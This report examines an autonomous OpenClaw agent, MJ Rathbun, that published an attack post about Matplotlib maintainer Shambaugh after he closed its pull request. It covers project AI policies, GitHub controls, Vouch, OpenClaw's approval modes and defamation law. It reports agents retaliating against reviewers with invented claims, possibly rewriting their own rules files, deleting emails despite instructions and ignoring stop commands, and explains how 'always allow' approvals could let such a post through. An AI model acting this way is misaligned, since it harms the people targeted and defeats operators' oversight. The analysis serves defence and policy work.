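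Wasser describes three recurring problems. Maintainers often don't know whether they are dealing with a person. One suspected that a contributor was an agent, pressed the point and found out it was a human. Contributors who rely on AI may also feel so self-sufficient that they never talk to the maintainers. Many of them open pull requests only to fill out a CV or a GitHub profile, a practice known as "karma farming". Some maintainers had embraced AI tools, others refused to use them, and some people had left the technology industry because of the strain.

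Fear of a public attack isn't among the three problems, but this is weak evidence about how common the fear is, because the group was small and the session was about AI tools generally. Wasser adds a warning from outside the session, having heard of people who use agents to build trust through useful contributions and then use them to do harm. Jia Tan did much the same by hand at XZ Utils. Wasser also recently banned an apparent agent from another project after it submitted dozens of pull requests within hours.

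### Was any of this a response to the attack?

Several rules predate the attack. scikit-learn was asking people not to submit pull requests from fully automated tools by February 2025, a year before MJ Rathbun wrote its post. Later that year, Wagtail, a system for managing websites, responded to "a surge in AI-led contributions" with its *Guidance for AI-led contributions*. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, had a policy by January 2026 explaining that AI shifts effort from the person who writes a change to the person who reviews it. Shambaugh likewise attributes Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule to a surge in low-quality contributions.

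Other projects began discussing AI contributions before the attack and finished after it. Cournapeau started NumPy's discussion on 6 February by asking whether finishing a numerical solver with AI would hurt its chances of acceptance. On 4 March the steering council proposed a disclosure form and a request that newcomers introduce themselves. In its message, which Cock (2026) forwarded in *Biopython and AI PRs*, the council declined to give "a prescriptive yes/no on AI" and left decisions to reviewers. NumPy later banned autonomous submissions. The attack could have influenced the ban, but NumPy doesn't say so in either the council's message or the policy, and the policy's wording closely follows SciPy's.

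The mapping program QGIS began voting on its policy on 17 February, less than a week after the story spread, but the policy was first suggested on 30 January. *Call for vote on QEP 408* (Rouault, 2026) includes that original suggestion, which was prompted by the arrival of "vibe coded pull requests", meaning code that people let AI write without checking it closely. GDAL, a library for geographic data, approved a policy on 20 February (Rouault, 2026, *Motion*). Rouault gives no reason in the motion but also proposed the QGIS policy, so the same concern is the most likely explanation.

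SciPy's case for a policy was also about the volume of AI pull requests. J-bowhay wrote that they were only increasing and that maintainers needed something they could point to. The stated reasons in the examples below vary, but none is retaliation by an agent.

| Kind of rule | Example | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Wagtail | 2025 | Surge in AI-led contributions |
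| A human answers for the code | LLVM | By January 2026 | Reviewers' limited time |
| No AI-written replies | NumPy | After 4 March 2026 | Community needs human contact |
| Beginner tasks closed to AI | silx | After 4 March 2026 | People should learn from them |
| No autonomous submissions | scikit-learn | By February 2025 | Contributing needs human judgement (current guide) |
| Limits on newcomers' AI use | mypy | By August 2026 | Growing long-term contributors |
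| Total ban | felix86 | Undated | Copyright; value of human work |

Projects also keep changing their rules without a specific incident prompting them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that half of the dedicated AI policy files it tracked had changed since their creation, often to tighten quality controls or clarify disclosure. GDAL revised its policy within three months. A rule that became stricter in spring 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the attack had an effect.

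### Does a rule protect the reviewer?

A written rule lets a maintainer present a rejection as the project's decision. j-bowhay wanted a policy partly for this reason, since maintainers could link to it when closing a pull request instead of writing a new explanation each time. A written rule also makes disputes easier to hand off. NumPy's steering council offered to help resolve controversial ones, so reviewers there can refer angry contributors to the council.

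But Matplotlib had a written rule too, and MJ Rathbun still blamed Shambaugh personally. GitHub shows which account closed a pull request, so an agent can blame that maintainer no matter how many people agreed on the rule.

Some rules leave the reviewer more open to dispute than others. NumPy rejects pull requests that its developers "deem to be 'AI slop'", and scikit-learn lets maintainers close automated submissions "at their sole discretion". Both rules give the reviewer freedom, but a contributor can claim that another reviewer would have decided differently. A flat ban on autonomous submissions leaves less to argue about once the reviewer knows that an agent is acting alone.

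A flat ban depends on who or what made the contribution, which MJ Rathbun called discrimination. NuttX's demand for hardware logs applies to everyone, so a rejected agent would find it harder to make that complaint. But a reviewer has to look at the logs, and an agent can invent them. Neutral rules also don't remove identity from reviewing entirely. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that acceptance already depends partly on a contributor's reputation, responsiveness and earlier dealings with the project.

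An unsupervised agent may never read the rule. Griffiths (2026), in an article for the GitHub Blog, argues that documentation alone doesn't work because agents read only the instructions in the folder where they are working. One participant in the SciPy debate made a similar point about people, writing that contributors who read the guidelines "were never a problem". MJ Rathbun probably hadn't read Matplotlib's guide carefully, since the agent promised in its apology, as Mossdorf quotes it, to read project guidelines more carefully in future.

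Scikit-learn now has a note asking AI assistants not to generate a pull request and to tell their users to engage with the project themselves. Such a note could prevent a dispute by stopping the agent before anyone has to reject its work. But an agent can ignore a request more easily than a technical limit on who may submit.

Enforcing a ban on agents can create new disputes, because maintainers have to decide who is an agent and, as the EuroPython example shows, they sometimes guess wrong. A contributor wrongly accused of being a bot would have a real grievance and might write about it. Asking contributors to explain their code is safer than accusing them, but it adds another round of review for the maintainer.

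Rules may be more useful after an attack than before one. *Tightening AI submission policy?* (2026) quotes GDAL's revised policy, which makes the human author responsible for every line of code and every comment they initiate, and applies the code of conduct to both. Under such a rule, the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun would be responsible for a comment linking to an attack post, even if the agent wrote it unprompted. Maintainers could ban the operator without first establishing who decided on the attack. A ban would matter to a contributor who needs a good reputation in the project, but an anonymous operator could open another account.

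## What can maintainers, code-hosting sites and agent makers do about an attack?

An agent's operator can best stop an attack post, because they can insist on reading each post before it goes online. Maintainers and GitHub can make it harder for an agent to submit code, or limit the damage after it publishes something. OpenClaw, the software MJ Rathbun ran on, has had an approval step since at least February 2026, but since April its default has been to run commands without asking.

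### What a maintainer can do

Before the attack, Shambaugh had removed his personal information from data brokers, which collect and sell people's details, and frozen his credit reports. A freeze stops lenders from checking a person's credit history, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow money in that person's name.

These precautions mainly protect against what strangers might do after reading an attack. They wouldn't have weakened the post much, because MJ Rathbun took its main evidence from Shambaugh's contributions to Matplotlib, and a maintainer can't hide that history without giving up public work.

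Shambaugh's quick reply gave readers his version of events, but he also needed a record of what the agent had done. After he asked for help, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract an account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh used the same method to collect fuller data, which he published. Anyone in his position should probably save the post, the discussion and the account's activity before replying, since an embarrassed operator may delete them.

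To guard against false claims of ownership, he also asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. Only a person who controlled the account could do both. Without this check, a prankster could have fooled him with a fake SOUL.md and confession.

A project can also avoid giving an agent one person to blame. A script or shared account could close agents' pull requests, with a link to the rule and an address that reaches the whole team. An agent could still look up who is on the team, and in the Matplotlib case Shambaugh's name was already on the issue. Closing pull requests automatically would make projects less personal for honest newcomers, and the maintainers at EuroPython were already unhappy about losing human contact.

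### GitHub's rules on agents and abuse

GitHub hosted both the pull request and the attack post, so its rules applied to both. GitHub allows automated accounts, but its terms of service require a human to create every account and make that person responsible for whatever happens on it. For business customers, GitHub also defines a "machine account", which a person registers with a valid email address and uses for automated tasks. GitHub therefore probably had an email address for MJ Rathbun's operator while Shambaugh was publicly asking who they were.

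The rules on content are harder to apply. GitHub bans defamatory material and harassment, but it doesn't necessarily treat disagreement, or criticism of projects, public figures and topics of public interest, as harassment. MJ Rathbun's complaint that Matplotlib turned away AI contributors was criticism of a project. The thoughts that MJ Rathbun invented for Shambaugh were closer to harassment, because they were about him rather than the project. GitHub's staff would have had to decide how to treat a post that contained both.

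The pull request did not obviously break any GitHub rule. GitHub treats empty or meaningless pull requests as disruptive, but this one contained a working change. The later comment linking to the attack might have counted as off-topic.

GitHub asks maintainers to moderate their own projects where possible and report abuse, and promises that its staff will investigate every report. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, but he doesn't say whether the company replied or took any action. The attack post was reportedly removed, but it is unclear whether GitHub was involved.

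Shambaugh's request was unusual, because most people would want an attack on them removed. Keeping the account let outsiders study what happened, but it also left the accusations searchable. GitHub could have taken the website offline and kept the activity record public, but it would also have had to remove the saved copies of the post.

### GitHub's new controls on pull requests

Before the attack, maintainers could already set 24-hour limits on who could comment, open issues or create pull requests on a project (GitHub, 2017). The limits were meant to let heated discussions cool down, so they would have suited the crowded argument under Matplotlib's pull request.

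On 13 February 2026, two days after the attack post, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two lasting controls. A project can switch off pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones, or restrict creating them to collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code directly. Under the second setting, everyone else can still read and comment on pull requests. GitHub had probably planned the settings before the attack, since the announcement doesn't mention it and two days is very little time to build them.

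In June, GitHub added a cap on how many open pull requests an outsider can have in one project. It then let projects restrict new issues to collaborators, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). In August, GitHub extended the cap so that an organisation can set it for all its projects at once, according to its post *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). A contributor who reaches the cap has to wait until one of their pull requests is merged or closed. Software could now enforce Matplotlib's rule that newcomers may have only one open pull request.

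GitHub has also made smaller changes. Since April, moderators have been able to mark a hidden comment as "Low Quality", and maintainers can see a contributor's role in the list of pull requests without opening each one (GitHub, 2026).

The collaborators-only setting is the strictest one that still lets a project use pull requests, but it has serious drawbacks. Most of the people credited in Matplotlib 3.11.0 probably couldn't change the code directly, so the setting would have shut them out. It would also defeat the purpose of good first issues, which are meant for newcomers.

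### Vouching for newcomers

Some projects try to admit newcomers without admitting everyone. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, built a system for this called Vouch to deal with worthless AI-generated pull requests. Willison wrote about it on 7 February (*Vouch*, 2026), three days before MJ Rathbun submitted its code to Matplotlib. More than 3,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by 16 February (Ecosyste.ms, *Vouch*, 2026), though bookmarks measure interest rather than use.

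Hashimoto's *Vouch* relies on one text file of usernames. A plain username means that someone the project trusts has vouched for that person, while a minus sign before it means that the project has denounced them. Maintainers can add a reason for denouncing someone. When someone opens a pull request, a script looks up their name in the file and can close the request if they aren't vouched for. Maintainers update the file by writing "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment. A project can also choose to block only denounced users.

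At Ghostty, a newcomer starts by opening a discussion that describes the change they want to make and why. They have to keep it short and write it themselves, without AI. If a maintainer approves and comments "!vouch", the newcomer can submit pull requests. Until then, the system closes any they submit. People who contributed before Ghostty adopted Vouch have to apply in the same way.

The delay matters most for small fixes, because someone who has spotted a one-line mistake may not bother to apply and wait for a volunteer to read the application. The ban on AI-written applications is also hard on people with weak English. NumPy, for example, lets them use AI for translation. But an application takes much less time to read than a pull request, and a newcomer who is refused hasn't yet wasted hours on the code.

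Projects can import each other's lists, so one vouch may admit a contributor to several projects. Denouncements can spread the same way. Ghostty publishes its denouncements as a list of "bad actors who have wasted our time", and lets other projects block those people automatically. This creates a new reputational risk, because a person mistaken for an agent by a maintainer could end up on a public blacklist. Ghostty reduces that risk by reserving denouncement for people who repeatedly break its rules or submit poor work.

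Vouching is also better at stopping careless contributors than patient ones. Jia Tan sent XZ Utils harmless patches for months and would probably have been vouched for easily. An agent can write a convincing application too, although MJ Rathbun's website would have identified it as an agent.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging AI agents $100 in bitcoin for each pull request. Another replied that a determined agent might extort the money from someone. An agent could also avoid the fee more simply, by claiming to be human.

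### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw supplies default text for SOUL.md and for a second file, AGENTS.md, which holds an agent's working rules. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* included the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." An older default AGENTS.md also included an instruction to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. MJ Rathbun's published SOUL.md had no instruction to ask first. If the default SOUL.md already contained one in February, the operator or the agent must have removed it.

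By late November, OpenClaw had narrowed the line in SOUL.md to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* now makes the same distinction and lets an agent publish posts that its user requested, or upload its own changes to files, without asking.

This makes sense for a household assistant, whose owner doesn't want to confirm an email they have just asked for. It is weaker protection against an agent like MJ Rathbun, because the operator's standing request for blog posts could cover the attack post, which the agent published by uploading its own files.

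Instructions of either kind work only if the language model follows them. Willison quotes an OpenClaw user who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, so the user had to run to the computer. Curtis, a reader of Shambaugh's blog who is building a more restricted agent, wrote that an operator relying on a text prompt has "a suggestion box" instead of a firewall.

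Instructions that a project writes for visiting agents have the same weakness. The Apache Software Foundation offers its projects a template that begins "Do not publish". Under it, an agent should write a draft and say that a person must send it. Agents are more likely to read such a file than a contributing guide, but nothing forces them to obey it.

OpenClaw also has a stronger safeguard, which its software enforces before a command runs. Ten days after the attack, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) said that the program checks whether the operator has already approved the command. If not, it can show the operator the command and the folder where it would run. The operator can allow the command once, always allow it or refuse. If nobody answers in time, the program refuses by default.

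The February documentation doesn't state whether these prompts were on by default. In an early April release, OpenClaw made "YOLO mode", its name for running commands without prompts, the default. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed it as the default in late November. Operators who want the approval step therefore have to find it and switch it on, which inattentive ones may not do.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional compromise called "auto" mode, in which a second language model reviews any command that the operator hasn't already approved. The model can let a low-risk command run once, and it passes doubtful ones to a person. It sees the command, the folder and some technical details. This should help it catch a command that deletes files, but it may not see the text of a blog post that a command would publish.

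### Which measures would have stopped MJ Rathbun?

The table applies each measure to the events of 10 and 11 February. Some of the measures didn't exist yet, so the last three columns show what they would probably have done.

| Measure | Available on 10 February? | Pull request | Attack post | Spread of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little personal data online | Yes | No effect | Less private material to use | No effect |
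| Same-day public reply | Yes | No effect | No effect | More attention, but fewer believers |
| Locking the pull request when closing it | Yes | No effect | No effect | No link in the discussion |
| Removal of the post by GitHub | Yes | No effect | No effect | Fewer readers, but copies survive |
| Collaborators-only pull requests | No, from 13 February | Prevented | Less likely | No effect |
| Cap on open pull requests | No, from June | No effect | No effect | No effect |
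| Vouch | Yes, as an experiment | Closed automatically | Less likely | No effect |
| Written instruction to ask first | Unclear | Prevented only if obeyed | Prevented only if obeyed | No effect |
| Operator approves each command | Yes, probably | Prevented only if refused | Prevented only if refused | No effect |
| Operator reads each post | Yes | No effect | Probably prevented | No effect |

Only GitHub's setting that limits pull requests to collaborators would reliably have prevented the agent's pull request. GitHub released it three days too late, and using it would have blocked pull requests from all newcomers to Matplotlib. A cap on each contributor's pull requests wouldn't have helped, since even the strictest cap allows a first one.

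With Vouch, a script would have closed the pull request without involving a maintainer. The agent would still have been refused, so it might have logged this as an obstacle and complained on its blog. The complaint would more likely have been about Matplotlib than about one person. But the agent might still have singled out a maintainer, because it had read the issue, which Shambaugh wrote, and if it had applied for a vouch, a named maintainer might have had to turn it down.

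Command approval would have given the operator a chance to stop the post, but probably not a good one. The approval prompt for the final upload would have shown a short technical command, not the text of the post. An operator used to harmless blog updates would have had little reason to open the file.

Choosing "always allow" would have removed even that chance. In the current version of OpenClaw, that choice covers only the same command in the same folder. But an agent can upload every new post with an identical command, so choosing "always allow" for one harmless post could also approve the attack.

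People also get used to approving whatever an agent asks to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably safe, but Anthropic thinks many users click without reading. MJ Rathbun's operator, who didn't want the agent to ask about comments on its pull requests, would probably have turned the prompts off.

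Showing the operator the full text before publication would have worked better, unless the operator wanted the attack. But the operator had chosen a blog to avoid getting messages from the agent, and approving each post would have meant getting them again.

Matplotlib's maintainers could have limited the spread by locking the pull request when they closed it. The agent then couldn't have posted its link there, and the 45-comment argument wouldn't have happened. But a lock also stops an honest contributor from asking what was wrong with their request. Here, it would have kept the agent from apologizing in the pull request, as Mossdorf quotes it planning to do.

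Another drawback of a lock is that it would have blocked the agent's link to the post. Without that link, the post could have stayed online for months before Shambaugh found it, and an employer or a chatbot might have found it first.

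## Who is responsible for an agent's attack, and what could the law do?

If an American court held anyone responsible for MJ Rathbun's attack post, it would most likely be the operator. But a defamation suit would probably fail, because most of the insults are opinions, which American law protects, and because the operator is anonymous. Shambaugh doesn't appear to have sued anyone. He has called for rules that would let a victim trace an agent to a person, and several legal scholars have proposed ways to do it.

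### The people and companies behind an agent

The operator is most closely connected to the post, because they gave the agent its accounts and told it to answer comments without asking. Shambaugh writes that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, at least in theory. The agent disputed this in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to an agent's prompt. This is wrong, because the operator could also have withdrawn its GitHub access or switched it off, as they eventually did.

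OpenClaw's developers had much less to do with the post. The software runs on the operator's computer. *Claws and Effect*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that OpenClaw uses a language model's answers to control a browser and run commands there. The developers don't need to see any of this, so they probably knew nothing about Shambaugh. A claim against them would have to be about the design, for instance that it let an agent rewrite its own personality file. They could reply that the operator should have supervised the agent.

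Each company whose model the agent used may have seen only part of the agent's activity. A model needs the relevant text as input, so the company whose model wrote the attack probably handled both the material on Shambaugh and the draft. A company whose model had only fixed bugs would have seen nothing unusual. If the operator ran an open-weight model at home, its developer would have seen none of the activity. In a passage of the statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator couldn't say which model had changed SOUL.md. Without logs, Shambaugh wouldn't know which company to sue.

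Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects GitHub, which hosted the post. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts carriers such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say, with publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. Section 230 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. Courts have generally applied it even after a victim complained, so GitHub could probably have left the post up without risking a defamation judgment.

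Model companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because their systems write the text. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes AI-generated content as unprotected by Section 230. Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* describes the question as unresolved where a user's prompts helped produce the output.

Suing the agent would achieve nothing, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Personhood alone wouldn't help a victim much. An agent with legal personhood would still have no representative and no assets, and there would be no way to make it stop, according to a law article excerpted in Marginal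 Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

### Fact or opinion?

Bernard Rhodes, a lawyer interviewed by The Daily Record (2025), doesn't expect defamation law to change because of AI. In the United States, a plaintiff has to prove that a factual statement was false and defamatory, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault and that it caused harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*.

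Shambaugh would have the most trouble showing that the post made a false statement of fact. A Hacker News commenter asked whether it contained any, and the passages Shambaugh quotes offer little evidence of one.

| What the agent wrote | Fact or opinion? | Could it support a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request and hid other bots' comments | Fact | No, it is true |
| He decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Mostly fact | Unlikely, since it is close to the reason he gave |
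| Matplotlib merged his 25% speedup but not the agent's 36% one | Fact | Unlikely, though the comparison misleads |
| The pull request "threatened him" | Guess about his state of mind | Unlikely |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | No |
| He acted out of "prejudice" | Opinion | Unlikely |
| Details that Shambaugh calls hallucinated | Fact, if specific | Possibly, if they are damaging |

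In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an accusation introduced with "I think" can still imply a fact that someone could prove false, rather than a mere opinion. But the agent introduced its guesses with "Here's what I think actually happened" and named the acts it based them on, so readers could see that it was speculating. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court ruled that harsher remarks than the agent's comments about insecurity were only opinions. An anonymous internet user had called a town councilman paranoid and written of his mental deterioration.

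True facts can be combined into a false statement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Microsoft's Bing merged the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. It joined them with the word "however", which made the educator look like a criminal. MJ Rathbun also used true figures in a misleading way, but it suggested hypocrisy, which is a judgement and much harder to disprove than a conviction.

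The hallucinated details are Shambaugh's best chance at a defamation claim, but he doesn't say which details he means. In a lawsuit, he would have to identify them and show that they made readers think less of him. An invented detail about the code might not hurt his reputation.

The charge of prejudice has a similar problem, because many people wouldn't think less of someone for being prejudiced against software. But the agent borrowed the language of discrimination against people, and some readers took its side.

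### Publication, fault and damage

Publication would be easy to prove, because the agent put the post on a public website and many people read it. It was easier to dispute in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won, because only one journalist had seen ChatGPT's false statements. The court also found that a reader wouldn't reasonably have taken them as fact, because ChatGPT warned of possible errors. *Law, disrupted* considers this reasoning vulnerable on appeal. Tedone (2026) says the case failed on relatively conventional grounds in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

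MJ Rathbun's operator could try a similar argument, since the website identified the author as an AI. But labeling something as AI-written doesn't warn readers that it may be false.

The level of fault Shambaugh would have to prove depends on whether he is a public figure. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence.

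The malice has to be a human's or a company's. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google because its chatbots falsely linked him to sexual assaults and other crimes. Volokh writes in Reason (2025) that malice in this case requires Google itself to have known the statements were false or been reckless about it, and that the AI's state doesn't count. By the same reasoning, the "Counterattack" heading in MJ Rathbun's log wouldn't prove malice by the agent's operator.

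If the operator really didn't read the post before it went up, they probably had no actual malice. But saying they didn't read it comes close to admitting negligence, because it means they let a program publish unchecked accusations about a real person.

A commenter on Hacker News suggested that Shambaugh became a limited public figure (a public figure for this one controversy) by blogging and giving interviews about the attack. This is unconvincing, because he did both in response to it. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court said that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making their target a public figure. The operator might have a stronger argument that Shambaugh was already a public figure before the attack, because he controls what goes into such widely used software.

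Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't decide that question. At that stage, Delaware requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed. Starbuck had repeatedly complained to Google, and he says its AI kept producing new falsehoods. MJ Rathbun's operator also heard about complaints and kept the agent running, but the post was already online by then, so the complaints don't prove what the operator knew when the agent published it.

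Adams also declined to dismiss Starbuck's theory that Google had built a bias against him into its AI, even though Starbuck said he had learned this from the chatbot. A court might therefore let Shambaugh cite the agent's log early in a case as an account of why it attacked him. The log would be weak evidence at trial, because language models can produce false explanations for what they did.

Damage would be difficult to prove too. Shambaugh lost time, but he hasn't reported losing work or money, and many readers supported him. Under the doctrine of defamation per se, some accusations require no proof of financial loss, traditionally including those of crime or unfitness for one's profession. Shambaugh could argue that the agent had called him unfit to review code, though he reviews it as a volunteer.

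### Can an operator blame the agent?

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). MJ Rathbun's operator used such a system, so they couldn't defend against a California claim by saying that the agent had acted alone.

AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new right to sue. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the post was false and damaging and that the operator was at fault, and the operator could argue that nobody could have foreseen the post. A court would also have to decide that California law applied, and the operator hasn't said publicly where they live.

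Other courts may reach a similar result without a statute. The law firm Jones Walker cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The firm concludes that an AI system's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense against liability.

The excuse works better against laws that require intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires it, and that intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody would be legally liable. This is less of a problem for defamation of a private person, where carelessness can be enough for liability.

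Two proposals in Congress would put more responsibility on AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so it wouldn't help someone attacked in a blog post. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. That might cover a smear, depending on how the final text defines harm, but the victim would still need to know whose model wrote it.

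### Suing someone without a name

Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub to hand over the email address and connection records for the agent's account. American courts protect anonymous speech, so they usually want to see evidence for the claim before they order this. In Delaware, *Doe v. Cahill* requires a plaintiff to support every part of the claim that doesn't depend on knowing who the speaker is.

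A judge who read the post as opinion would refuse, early in the case, to unmask the operator, so Shambaugh would never get to ask what the operator had known or ordered. Even a successful request for the operator's identity might produce only a throwaway email address.

Cost is another obstacle. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that suing for libel is extremely expensive and that the best a victim can usually do is win "in the court of public opinion". Shambaugh largely did that with his blog. Many states also let defendants seek early dismissal of suits over public speech and recover their legal fees, so a volunteer with a weak claim could end up paying the operator's lawyer. Even a volunteer who won would collect little from an operator with no money.

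### Would another country's law help?

English law is more favourable to claimants in that the defendant has to prove a damaging statement was true. But the claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation, and honest opinion is a defence. Claimants also have only one year from publication to sue, whereas Florida allows two, as UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes. For the attack post, that year ends in February 2027.

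A claimant in England can put more pressure on the host. A website can lose one of its main defences if the claimant can't identify the author and the website doesn't respond properly to a notice of complaint. EU law protects hosts only if they act quickly once they know about illegal content. A maintainer in Europe could therefore get a defamatory post removed without finding the operator, but only if the post is unlawful.

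European courts may also be less willing to accept the argument that readers should distrust AI. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI search summaries that had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves, and Google is contesting the ruling. The case concerned a company's own product, so it is more relevant to a victim suing an AI company than to one suing a hobbyist.

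Canadian law may fit MJ Rathbun's case best. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* explains that plaintiffs there don't have to prove carelessness or intent. The firm thinks courts could hold someone liable for giving an agent certain roles and objectives, or for failing to add safeguards. SOUL.md and the operator's instruction to blog would be relevant. But American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of American protections for speech, so a Canadian judgment might achieve little against an operator in the United States.

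### Proposals for tracing agents

In his third post, Shambaugh calls for a way to identify AI agents, liability for operators, traceable ownership, and obligations on platforms to enforce these rules. American law already provides much of the liability. A Hacker News commenter argued that an operator would be responsible, directly or through negligence, for most harms their agent causes. Shambaugh, however, did not know who operated the agent that attacked him.

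Kolt (2026), in a law review article on AI agents, discusses visibility and liability among the implications for regulation. The two are connected because liability rules are of little use to a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. In MJ Rathbun's case, every legal route to compensation from the operator starts with finding them. The article excerpted by Marginal Revolution tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and product liability, on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that all five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible.

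The philosopher Seth Lazar compares the norms that agents need with those for dogs off the leash. People generally accept a loose dog if it behaves well around strangers and comes when its owner calls. For agents, this would mean testing how they handle rejection before letting them publish alone, and stopping them promptly when someone complains. MJ Rathbun's operator waited six days to do so. Norms aren't enough, though, because an anonymous operator doesn't have to face the people affected, as a dog's owner, who is usually nearby, does.

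An agent-identity scheme would link an agent to its operator, as a tag links a dog to its owner. The operator would prove their identity to a trusted issuer, which would give the agent a digital credential. When the agent tried to open an account, GitHub would check that the credential was valid, without necessarily learning the operator's name. If the agent caused harm, a court could order the issuer to reveal the name, and the issuer could suspend the credential.

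AI Frontiers describes a design of this kind from a workshop. It recommends limiting the data that IDs collect and setting clear rules on who may use that data. A person can copy, split or merge agents, so the scheme has to record which agent came from which and what each may do.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. In its opening hypothetical, someone asks for a faster home internet connection. One agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies, so it is hard to say which AI did what. Shambaugh would have needed only thin identification, because one account published the post and he wanted to know who ran it.

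The proposal in Marginal Revolution goes further, borrowing from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Besides registration and identification, it would require proof that the operator can pay for damage and a way to suspend an agent. The financial requirement would help victims of operators with no money, but it could also price out hobbyists.

These were still mostly proposals in late 2026, and GitHub seems to have had no agreed identity standard that it could require of every agent. Srinivasan notes that OpenAI and Google already offer tools for connecting agents from different companies. Such connections make tracing harder, because several companies' agents may contribute to one harmful act. Srinivasan urges policymakers to require tracing before harm occurs and courts have to improvise.

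Even with an ID scheme, Shambaugh might not have got the operator's name, since a court could have treated the post as protected opinion and refused to order the name disclosed. A rule requiring the ID issuer to forward complaints would have been more useful to him, because he could have contacted the operator the same day without learning who they were. Instead, he had to appeal publicly for the operator to get in touch, and several days passed before they published their statement.

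### Would malicious operators register?

A Hacker News commenter objected that people who use agents for abuse won't register them. Another predicted that ordinary users would have to disclose their agents while governments and well-resourced attackers ignored the law. Both are probably right about determined attackers, who could run an open model and pass the agent off as a person.

Registration would work better on careless operators, who have less reason to hide before anything goes wrong. It is unclear whether MJ Rathbun's operator would have registered. They let the agent identify itself as an AI, but hid their own name and spread its work across several companies.

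Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes encouraging operators to register by limiting their liability if they do, much as company law limits what shareholders can lose. Courts could remove that protection from people who abused it. The proposal might attract businesses, but victims can already find and sue them. An anonymous hobbyist has less reason to register, because they can avoid paying anything by staying hidden.

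Websites could make registration more attractive by restricting unregistered agents. But an agent can avoid the restriction by claiming to be human, and a site that wanted to stop this would have to check everyone's identity, so people would lose their anonymity too. Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some of them to avoid the kind of harassment that Shambaugh experienced.

Having an issuer keep the names private would reduce this harm. It would also protect operators from mobs, a concern for one Hacker News commenter, who thought "a hundred thousand angry strangers with pitchforks" weren't the right kind of accountability. But the issuer's records could leak, and a government could demand them to identify a critic. The risk is much smaller if only declared agents need an ID, but then an operator could avoid the requirement by passing an agent off as a person.
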